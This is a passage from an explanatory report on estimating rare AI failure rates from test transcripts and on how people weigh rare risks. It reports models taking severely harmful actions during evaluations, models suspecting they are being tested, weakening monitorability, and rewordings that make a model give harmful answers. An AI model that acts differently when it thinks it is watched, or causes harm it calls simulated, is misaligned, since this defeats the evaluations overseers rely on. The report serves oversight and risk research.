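4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert that score back to a probability.

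The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. A deployment of 100,000 queries should then contain one with an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60. The developer could make this forecast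 from a test of 1,000 queries in which the model never failed.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for a deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so a minority must have been wrong by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

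The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. At that ratio, a developer could extrapolate from 1,000 test queries to a million, but public models process billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but checking this would require millions to billions of queries. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments did not cover changes in what users ask for.

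To save money, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of any harmful answer. They tested five open models, putting each of 313 harmful queries to each model 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each one once, and responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

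Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from the altered model, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original model then gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

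Such a sample gives a reader many examples of a rare failure and also supports an estimate of its rate. She would need the sampling weights, however, because without them she would think that half of all answers were harmful. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

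Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Researchers had another model reword each query 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one query, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A developer that tests only one wording could therefore record a negligible risk for a harmful request that the model will often answer when a user phrases it slightly differently.

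The forecasts have done worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

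Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random noise tends to make the forecasts too high, while missing a rare kind of input in the test makes them too low. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts can't account for this kind. Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance with a single model, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss an important kind of prompt than a sample of real users' prompts.

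As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risk scores follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its scores without becoming safer, and suggest checking it with measurements not used in training.

### Failures that share a cause

The formulas for random transcripts assume that runs fail independently, but the four incidents at Anthropic were not independent. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration left Claude with internet access that, according to the prompt, it did not have. The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, described this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, "rather than four independent model failures."

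In a simulated replication, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and that two newer models behaved this way roughly 30% of the time. A failure can therefore be rare overall because the situation that leads to it is rare, even if the model behaves badly in most such situations. If the situation becomes common, perhaps because a company connects more of its agents to the internet, the overall failure rate can rise steeply without any change in the model.

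Even a large sample can miss a failure entirely when many runs share a hidden cause. Suppose a faulty update disables an agent's safeguard on one day in 1,000, and the agent fails in half of its runs on such a day and never otherwise. Its average failure rate is 0.05%. A regulator who draws 10,000 transcripts from one randomly chosen day will find no failures 99.9% of the time, and the rule of three will then give an upper limit of 0.03%. That limit should fall below the true rate no more than 5% of the time, but here it does so 99.9% of the time. Drawing the same number of transcripts as ten from each of 1,000 days would give a 63% chance of including a bad day.

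For milder cases, survey statisticians calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about a rate:

effective size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of transcripts from each setting and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a setting. If a developer supplies 10,000 transcripts, 100 from each of 100 test settings, and the correlation is 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 917 independent transcripts. A reader who knows only the total will greatly overestimate how much evidence the set provides.

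A shared cause also makes the worst day worse. If the agent with the faulty update performs a million runs a day, it averages 500 failures a day, but it has none on 999 days out of 1,000 and about 500,000 on the remaining day. An official who prepared for 500 failures a day would be badly unprepared for that day.

### Tests that the model recognizes

Most of the transcripts that developers give regulators come from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In the technical report behind AISI's figures, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor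 models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may behave just as it would otherwise. But in the worst case, where this suspicion always suppresses the misbehavior, most of the sample would be useless if the suspicion arose in 96% of transcripts. Out of 1,000 test transcripts with no failures, only about 40 would show how the model acts without the suspicion. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 7.5% on the failure rate without suspicion, not 0.3%.

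It is unclear how close the truth is to this worst case. Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for test awareness that shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Earlier in the year, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed the possibility that test awareness was more common than it believed as a limitation of its case.

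Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might have acted more carefully if they had thought the targets were real, so the 30% rate could overstate how often they would cause harm in real use. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

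Even a developer's own experts can misread a transcript for this reason. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran the models from points within the transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's statements alone could not support firm conclusions about its beliefs. An official who reads only the original transcript cannot run this check.

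### Catastrophes that have never happened

No transcript can show a catastrophe that has never occurred, and a developer cannot rule one out by pointing to a long clean record. If its models have completed *n* runs without a catastrophe, the probability of one per run could still be as high as 3/*n*, by the rule of three. At that rate, the next *n* runs would produce three catastrophes on average, and at least one with a probability of 95%. These figures are the same whether *n* is a thousand or a billion, so a longer clean record does not put a lower limit on the risk from an equal number of future runs.

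Another calculation first treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the clean record. It gives about a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next *n* runs. Both calculations show that a clean record alone cannot justify the label "very low" for the next *n* runs, let alone for a period when people use more capable models more heavily. Neither 95% nor 50% is a sensible estimate of the real risk, because both calculations ignore everything else people know about the models.

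Developers therefore have to argue from other evidence, as Anthropic did with the chain of claims behind its August rating. An analyst could turn such an argument into simulated outcomes by giving each step a number. Suppose she enters a 1% chance per year that a model makes a serious attempt at sabotage, a 10% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that it then leads to a catastrophe. In a million simulated years, about 100 will include a catastrophe, or 1 in 10,000. If she changes the first number to 5%, about 500 will. Simulating more years brings the result closer to the product of her three inputs, but it doesn't test any of them. Officials who see the simulated years may get a better sense of how rare a 1-in-10,000 event is, but they have no more reason to believe that 1 in 10,000 is the right figure.

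## Choices between gambles: how large the gap is and why it arises

In laboratory choices between gambles, the description–experience gap averages about 10 percentage points, and about 20 when one of the options is safe. Much of the gap arises because small samples contain too few rare outcomes, but some of it usually remains when people have nearly the same information whether they read the probabilities or sample the outcomes. These experiments are a weak guide to AI failures that happen once in 10,000 runs, because even the rarest outcomes in the best-known experiments had a probability of 2.5%.

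### A sure loss or a 10% chance of a larger one

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* reports an experiment with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half used the sampling paradigm, clicking two buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 students answered each problem in each format.

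One problem resembles the official's decision about a costly safeguard. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, with no loss otherwise. The gamble's average loss is 3.2 points, slightly worse than the sure loss. Among students who read these figures, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who drew samples instead.

Samplers were less afraid of a rare loss and also less attracted to a rare prize. When the same amounts were gains, 48% of readers but only 20% of samplers preferred a 10% chance of winning 32 points to a certain 3 points. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on all six problems, by 36 percentage points on average.

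Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave the same six problems to students in Basel, Switzerland. They compared three groups of about 40 samplers with a single group of 110 readers. The second and third groups of samplers played for ten times as much money as the first, and the third had to draw 100 times before choosing. These are the results for the loss problem, with the median number of draws across all six problems:

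| Samplers | Median draws | Readers who took the gamble | Samplers who took the gamble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haifa, 2004 | 15 | 36% | 72% | 36 points |
| Basel, low stakes | 11 | 63% | 89% | 26 points |
| Basel, higher stakes | 33 | 63% | 64% | 1 point |
| Basel, higher stakes and 100 required draws | 100 | 63% | 70% | 7 points |

With larger samples, the gap on this problem became too small to distinguish from zero, but it shrank less on the other problems. The average gap across all six problems was 27 points for the first group, 13 for the second and 17 for the third, so tripling the sample from 33 draws to 100 did not reduce it further.

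Most readers in Haifa avoided the gamble, while most readers in Basel took it, although both groups had read the same probability. The Basel readers answered online, and the researchers paid only one of them, chosen at random, which may have affected their choices. Whatever the reason, a written 10% chance of a large loss does not reliably make people cautious. The gap between readers and samplers can be large even when most people in both groups accept the risk.

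### The average across many experiments

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined the original records from 80 data sets. In these data sets, 4,400 people made 45,239 choices after drawing samples, and 2,208 people made 31,353 choices after reading descriptions.

One measure of the gap compares how often readers and samplers chose the option that a person would favor if they gave the rare outcome a lot of weight. If the rare outcome is a prize, this is the gamble that offers it, and if it is a loss, this is the other option. Readers chose this option 9.7 percentage points more often than samplers did on average, and the difference was in this direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison. On a second measure, which counts how many choices agree with the predictions of prospect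 theory, the gap was 13.4 points.

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one of the options is safe:

| Choice | Rarest outcome below about 15% | Rarest outcome above about 15% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe option, one gamble | 23.5 points | 17.1 points | 19.7 points |
| Two gambles | 6.7 points | −2.7 points | 2.1 points |

When both options are gambles, each can contain a rare outcome. A person who neglects both rare outcomes may choose the same option as a person who exaggerates both, because the errors cancel. Such choices are also less likely to reveal an existing gap. On the prospect-theory measure, the gap for choices between two gambles was 7.5 points, so we can't conclude that it disappears.

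The overall average of 9.7 points therefore depends on the mix of problems. Most of the studies used problems with a safe option, but only 28% of the choices in this comparison included one, because two studies contributed a very large number of choices between two gambles.

An official deciding whether to require a safeguard with a known cost is choosing between a nearly sure loss and a gamble, so the 20-point figure is more relevant. An official deciding which of two models an agency should buy, each with its own rare failures, is choosing between two gambles. Her decision may depend much less on whether she reads failure rates or transcripts. Many real decisions fall between these cases because a safeguard usually leaves some risk.

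Wulff and colleagues also looked at experiments in which every draw pays out, so that people learn from the consequences of their own repeated choices. The average gap in these experiments was 21.4 points, but 86% of the choices included a safe option. When they compared similar problems, the gap was more than 20 points in both kinds of experiment. People seem to be about as sensitive to rare outcomes when they receive the payoffs as when they only observe them.

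### Samples that leave out the rare outcome

The simplest explanation of the gap is that people who sample see too few rare outcomes. In the data Wulff and colleagues collected, people who could stop whenever they liked drew a median of 20 times from the two options together, and only 14 times when one option was safe. In 36% of choices, at least one possible outcome, typically the rare one, had never appeared in their draws. The frequencies they had seen matched the true probabilities in 1% of cases.

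The Haifa students' choices depended strongly on the outcomes they happened to draw. Across all six problems, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Small samples also make choices look easier than they are. If someone tries the losing gamble seven times and sees no loss, it looks obviously better than losing 3 points. If she sees one loss of 32, its average loss appears to be 4.6 points, and it looks obviously worse. The true average loss is 3.2 points, which makes the choice close, but no sample of seven draws can have that average. Across the experiments, the median difference between the options' averages was about 40% in people's samples and 19%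 in the descriptions.

Samplers chose the option that had done better in their own sample 89% of the time when the sample lacked one of the outcomes, and 66% of the time when it included every outcome. Readers chose the option with the higher true average only 55% of the time. So a sampler can reason sensibly from a misleading sample and still make a worse choice than a reader.

If sampling error explained the whole gap, the gap would disappear when samples matched the true probabilities. Experimenters have tried to produce this match by raising the stakes, requiring many draws, controlling the order of outcomes, or basing the probabilities given to readers on the outcomes samplers drew. In the studies of this kind that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted mean of 14.8.

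The gap in studies that reduced or eliminated sampling error is larger than the overall average of 9.7 points, probably because these studies mostly offered a safe option, for which the usual gap is 19.7 points. Compared with that figure, better samples reduced the gap by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the studies used different problems and several only reduced sampling error.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the method. Camilleri and Newell found both the smallest and the largest gaps in the range in a single experiment. The gap was largest when a computer steered the samples toward the true probabilities, and smallest when they kept only the choices for which experience and description were equivalent. Yoking has its own problem, because it can make the choice trivial. If the sampler never saw the rare prize, the reader has to choose between "0 for certain"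 and "3 for certain," and any two sensible people will pick the same one.

To avoid these difficulties, Wulff and colleagues searched their data for people whose samples happened to be accurate. They found 3,681 choices in which the sampled frequency of the main outcome was within a tenth of its true value. Six problems had enough such choices to examine separately, and a gap remained in five.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several explanations in a single experiment with 198 participants. People valued gambles on decks of colored cards, with prizes of up to £16 and probabilities as low as 2.5%. One group read the percentage of each color. The other four groups turned over cards:

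| Cards seen | Did they know it was the whole deck? | Record of the cards on screen? |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Yes | Yes |
| All 40 | Yes | No |
| All 40 | No | Yes |
| 18 of 40 | No | Yes |

The people in the first row had the same information as the readers, so any difference between them would come from the format. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of memory. The group in the third row had seen accurate frequencies but could not be sure they were accurate. Only the last group had samples that differed from the true probabilities.

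The average gap between the readers and the other groups was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing the rare color too seldom in the sample was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. Format, memory and uncertainty about the deck each moved choices in the expected direction, but by too little to rule out chance. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

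Format and memory together had a clearer effect. People who had turned over the whole deck without a record gave rare prizes less weight than people who read the stated probabilities. Similarly, an official who reads 200 transcripts without keeping a tally may be less able to say how many contained a failure than someone who has the count.

### Recent outcomes and the decision to stop

Researchers have also suspected that people pay too much attention to the last few outcomes they see. This would make a small sample even smaller in effect, and the rare outcome even easier to miss. Of the 21 earlier analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later draws had more influence, nine found no difference, and two found that earlier draws had more.

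The pooled data largely resolve the disagreement. When people could decide when to stop sampling, the later part of their sample predicted their choice better than the earlier part, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. There was no such difference when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory is an unlikely cause, because the fixed samples were usually longer and would have put more strain on memory.

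A better explanation may be that people stop when they see something that settles the question. A person who draws a loss of 32 might immediately stop and choose the other button. Her last draw then agrees with her choice because it prompted the choice. Wulff and colleagues point out that stopping in this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare events. A gap also remained in experiments with 100 required draws, where we would expect no recency effect based on the pooled data. Recency therefore seems to be at most a minor cause of the gap.

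Stopping rules could still matter to a regulator. A company that sends five random transcripts fixes the sample, so the order should make little difference. But an official who may ask for more until she is satisfied is like a person who stops sampling when she likes. Suppose the failure rate is 1%, and many officials each read random transcripts until they find a failure. If each estimated the rate as one divided by the number of transcripts she read, the estimates would average about 4.7%. An agency can avoid this error by deciding in advance how many transcripts to read.

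### How much weight a stated probability receives

Sampling error explains why samplers might neglect a rare outcome. To explain why readers might exaggerate it, psychologists usually turn to prospect theory and its decision weights. In the version that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, the weight for a loss with probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*⁰·⁶⁹ ÷ (*p*⁰·⁶⁹ + (1 − *p*)⁰·⁶⁹)¹·⁴⁵

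The exponent 0.69 is their median estimate from people's choices, and 1.45 is 1 ÷ 0.69. For a 10% chance, 0.1⁰·⁶⁹ is 0.204 and 0.9⁰·⁶⁹ is 0.930. Their sum, 1.134, raised to the power 1.45 is 1.2, and 0.204 ÷ 1.2 is 0.17. A person whose choices fit the formula treats a 10% chance of a loss as if it were about 17%.

Hau and colleagues also give the theory's formula for values, in which the felt size of a loss of *x* points is proportional to *x*⁰·⁸⁸. By this formula, a loss of 32 points feels like 21.1, and a sure loss of 3 feels like 2.6. With a weight of 0.17, the gamble feels like a loss of 3.6, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the sure loss. With a weight of 0.1, the gamble feels like a loss of 2.1, so the theory predicts that they will take the gamble. The predicted choice changes at a weight of about 0.125.

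A Haifa student who took the gamble after sampling may have treated 10% as exactly 10%, since the theory predicts that such a person would take it. The choices therefore show that samplers gave the rare loss less weight than readers did, but not that samplers gave it less weight than it deserved.

Direct estimates of the weight samplers give to rare events conflict. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and three found overweighting that was milder than when people were told the probabilities. One found weights close to the true probabilities, and two were inconclusive. Cubitt and colleagues looked only at people with accurate samples and found that samplers, like people told the probabilities, generally overweighted rare events. If that holds more widely, officials who read a large and representative set of transcripts might still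 overreact to a rare failure, though probably less than officials who read only the rate.

The same formula gives striking results for smaller probabilities:

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0072% | 72 |

Each tenfold fall in the probability roughly doubles the exaggeration. If the formula held throughout, people who read about a one-in-a-million catastrophe would act as if it were 72 times as likely as it is. The last row is unreliable, however, because one in a million is 25,000 times smaller than the smallest probability tested in the experiments in Haifa and in Nottingham, where Cubitt and colleagues worked. The figure also depends on the curve Tversky and Kahneman chose, and other curves fit the same data.

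Researchers also often use a formula by Drazen Prelec. With suitable settings, exp(−0.879 × (−ln *p*)⁰·⁸⁴), it gives the same weights as the formula above at 10% and 2.5%, so an experiment using only those probabilities could not distinguish the two formulas. But Prelec's formula weights a one-in-a-million chance at about 340 times its true probability, almost five times the weight the other formula gives it. Some people may also treat such a small chance as zero, which neither formula allows.

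An analyst applying the formula to AI would also have to decide which probability to enter. The agent that deletes records fails in 0.01% of runs, and the formula exaggerates that probability by a factor of 17. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one deletion is about 10%, which the formula exaggerates by a factor of 1.7. Over a million runs, a deletion is practically certain, and the formula barely changes the probability. All three figures describe the same agent, so the number of runs a developer chooses to report on could matter as much as whether it presents a rate or a set of transcripts.

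### A count in place of a probability

Another difference is that a person who has drawn samples doesn't know the true probability, however carefully she counted, while a reader of a stated probability has been told it. Someone who reads a count of failures has the same uncertainty as the person who drew samples. If this uncertainty causes part of the gap, then "3 failures in 1,000 runs" may lead to different decisions than "a failure rate of 0.3%."

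Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, measure the uncertainty as the probability that each option is better on average. In the loss problem, the gamble is better if the chance of losing 32 points is below 3 ÷ 32, or 9.4%. A reader who is told that the chance is 10% therefore knows that the sure loss is better. If someone instead sees only ten draws from the gamble, one of them a loss, and considered every probability equally likely beforehand, there is about a 28% chance that the gamble is better. If she sees no losses in ten draws, the chance that the gamble is better is 66%.

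The same calculation applies to safeguards. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if a model fails in more than 0.2% of runs. An official who knows that the rate is 0.3% should require the safeguard. An official who knows only that there were 3 failures in 1,000 runs should be about 86% confident that it is worthwhile, if she starts from the same assumption, so she has a legitimate reason to hesitate that the first official lacks.

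Klingebiel and Zhu compared three groups to separate this kind of uncertainty from the experience of sampling. The first group drew samples. The second read a record of what a person in the first group had drawn and knew that it was only a sample. The third read the same proportions, presented as true probabilities. All three knew which payoffs were possible, and both groups with samples could see the full record while choosing, so forgetting could not explain a difference. The researchers ran the experiment with 214 students and again with 299 online workers.

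Moving from a stated probability to a described sample accounted for a third of the total gap, and moving from reading a sample to drawing one accounted for the other two-thirds. Both estimates are imprecise. People who drew samples had 1.58 times the odds of choosing as if they underweighted the rare outcome, compared with people given stated probabilities (95% interval 1.10 to 2.26). Compared with people who read samples, they had 1.36 times the odds (95% interval 0.96 to 1.95), so drawing the sample may have made no difference.

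They also estimated the exponent in a weighting formula of the same form as the one for losses above. An exponent below 1 implies that people overweight small probabilities, and one above 1 implies that they underweight them:

| What people received | Exponent (95% interval) | Implied weight on a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A stated probability | 0.78 (0.63 to 1.13) | 15% |
| A described sample | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.34) | 11% |
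| A sample they drew themselves | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.64) | 6% |

On these estimates, people who read a count came closest to giving a rare outcome its proper weight. This is encouraging for developers who report results as "*k* failures in *n* runs," but the intervals overlap so much that this ordering of the groups could be due to chance. In the student experiment, the people who drew samples took part in earlier sessions than the other two groups, so the groups could have differed in other ways. An older experiment by Rakow and colleagues, which also showed people samples that others had drawn, found a gap of only 4.8 points.

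There is better evidence that people account for the uncertainty in a sample. People chose an option more often the more strongly a sample favored it. This relationship was nearly three times as steep for people who read samples as for people who read probabilities, and more than four times as steep for people who drew samples themselves. As a result, people with samples more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Part of the apparent neglect of rare events may therefore be a reasonable response to incomplete evidence.

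Klingebiel and Zhu's study provides little evidence about zero, the count that a careful developer will most often report. Their main analysis excluded samples in which only one of the gamble's outcomes had appeared, because the matching probabilities would have presented no risk. It also excluded samples of fewer than five draws. Their results therefore apply better to "3 failures in 1,000 runs" than to "0 failures in 1,000 runs," where the difference between a count and a stated probability could be much larger. A reader who sees "0 in 1,000" knows that the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and so may see a reason to pay for a safeguard that would seem pointless if the true rate were stated as "0%."

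### How far the results apply to AI failures

Psychologists in this field usually call an outcome rare if its probability is 20% or less, a limit that the researchers in Haifa chose "somewhat arbitrarily." An AI agent that deleted customers' records in 20% of its runs would never reach the market. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, nearly every official who reads a practical number of transcripts will see no example of it, like the participants who never saw the rare outcome. Sampling error should then matter far more than it does in the laboratory, and subtler causes such as recency and format should matter less.

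Participants in sampling experiments usually start without knowing what the buttons might pay, so they can easily ignore an outcome they have never seen. An official who has read news reports of unauthorized deletions knows that they can happen, even if none appears in her transcripts. Klingebiel and Zhu note that earlier experiments in which people knew the possible outcomes showed little underweighting of rare ones, and sometimes overweighting. The classic experiments are therefore a closer match for failures nobody has thought of than for known ones.

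The stakes were also tiny. In Haifa the larger loss was worth 64 cents, and even with the higher stakes in Basel it was worth about $13. Wulff and colleagues found no evidence that the gap changed when participants' pay depended on their choices, but none of these payments is comparable to the harm a disaster would do. Higher stakes made people in Basel draw three times as many samples. An official with a serious decision to make would presumably also read more, but she could not read the 30,000 transcripts she would need for a good chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure.

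The students in these experiments lost their own money, whereas officials decide for other people and may worry about blame as well as harm. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster that a report had mentioned might give a written probability more weight than the students did. Or she might approve a model because she can point to a "very low" label if something goes wrong.

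## Experiments that give people both the number and the outcomes

A regulator who reads transcripts will usually also have the developer's stated rate, whereas most people in the gambling experiments had only probabilities or only outcomes. When people have both, they often give more weight to the outcomes they have seen. The stated number still has some influence, especially when people receive it before they start making decisions.

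### A warning before or after safe experience

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) warned people about a rare loss that almost none of them ever saw. Participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button paid 13 cents 99.9% of the time and otherwise cost the player $15. Everyone received the same warning of a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half received it before the first round, and the other half after round 50, with a note that it had been true all along.

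To a person who reasons consistently, the order should not matter. Nor did 50 safe rounds give anyone a reason to doubt the warning, because at a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 95% of such runs contain no loss. Yet people who had made choices before the warning took more risk in the second half:

| What people did in rounds 1–50 | Risky choices in rounds 51–100, warned early | Risky choices in rounds 51–100, warned late |
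|---|---|---|
| Chose, and saw the result of the chosen button | 44% | 63% |
| Chose, and saw the results of both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| Chose, with any loss deducted only at the end | 46% | 71% |
| Only watched the results of both buttons | 77% | No significant difference |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the next two are statistically significant. In those two versions, both groups saw the same results before round 51, so different experience of the buttons cannot explain why they chose differently.

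In the first version, the late warning reduced how often people chose the risky button from 84% to 63%, but they did not become as cautious as those who had known from the start. Barron and colleagues estimated that habit, meaning choices carried over from the first half, explained 10% to 30% of the difference between the groups. The rest came from a lasting difference in how willing people were to take the risk.

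The version in which people only watched is the closest to reading transcripts. The timing of the warning made no clear difference in that version, although an experiment with 60 participants could have missed a modest one. Even people who received the warning first later chose the risky button 77% of the time. In a separate experiment, 50 people read full descriptions of both buttons and decided all 100 plays in advance, and only about a quarter of their choices were risky. Watching safe outcomes may therefore have made people much more willing to take a risk whose probability they knew. The comparison is loose because the watchers also kept seeing results while they were choosing.

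It is hard to say which group chose better. The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents a press, so someone who wanted only to maximize average earnings would have chosen it every time. Barron and colleagues argue that early warnings move people's choices closer to those they make with a full description.

They also cite a case from medicine. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest label warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. This was not a controlled experiment. Repeat users also had a better reason than the button-pressers to trust their experience, because someone who has taken a drug for months without trouble has learned something about how her body reacts to it.

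### When the description stays in view

Barron's participants received their warning once, but in other experiments people can reread the full description before every choice, and it often still loses influence. Hertwig and Wulff discuss an analysis of 14 well-known patterns in choices between described gambles, such as the extra appeal of a certain gain. Most of the patterns disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices and seen the results, even though they still had the full description. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that outcomes may be so persuasive because learning from them takes little effort and people treat their own experience as authoritative.

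Hertwig and Wulff also report that a description affects choices less when the task, and therefore the description, becomes too complicated. If this applies to AI, a failure rate that takes several pages of test conditions to understand may lose its influence sooner than a simple one.

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) found that people were more likely to pay for protection when a risk was stated over a longer period. People often ignore a 1% chance of a flood each year, but the same risk amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. Earlier research suggested that the effect of presenting the larger figure would fade as people made repeated decisions and saw that no flood had come. Across six high-stakes experiments, the effect stayed the same size, and the researchers had predicted that it would last.

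This effect is a difference between people who read a long-term probability and people who read a short-term one. It would stay the same if quiet years made both groups equally careless, so it does not show that the number outweighed experience. It does suggest that a developer's choice between reporting a rate per run and a probability per year could still affect an official long after she starts seeing outcomes. However, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people responded less to the size of a probability when it covered a longer period.

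### Disaster news that mostly reports no disaster

*Rare disaster information can increase risk-taking*, by Ben Newell, Tim Rakow, Eldad Yechiam and Michael Sambur, found that more information about disasters could make people less cautious. Newell described the experiment in a 2015 article for his university, UNSW. Participants, mostly students, chose 400 times which of three simulated villages to live in. They earned points each round and lost many points if a disaster hit their house. One village was safe but earned them fewer points.

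*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two risky villages. In one, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 10 and hit 9% of the houses, so a house in either village had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. A table of these risks stayed on the screen throughout, so the groups differed only in the news they received. One group learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house, a second learned about their whole village, and a third learned about both risky villages.

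The third group took the most risk. Newell attributes this to full news also showing people how often nothing bad happened. If disasters in the two villages are independent, 89% of rounds (0.99 × 0.90) have no disaster in either village. Over 400 rounds, a person with full news would learn of about 44 rounds with a disaster and 356 without one. A person who lived in the safe village and received news only about her own house would learn nothing about what happened in the risky villages.

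The evidence for this effect is now weak. The researchers repeated the comparison between local news and full news with 242 participants, twice as many as in the original two experiments, and full news did not increase risk-taking. This replication was preregistered, which makes it harder to dismiss. Newell also mentions an analysis of house sales after California's Loma Prieta earthquake, which suggested that buyers became less worried as information about earthquakes spread, but many other things could have affected those sales.

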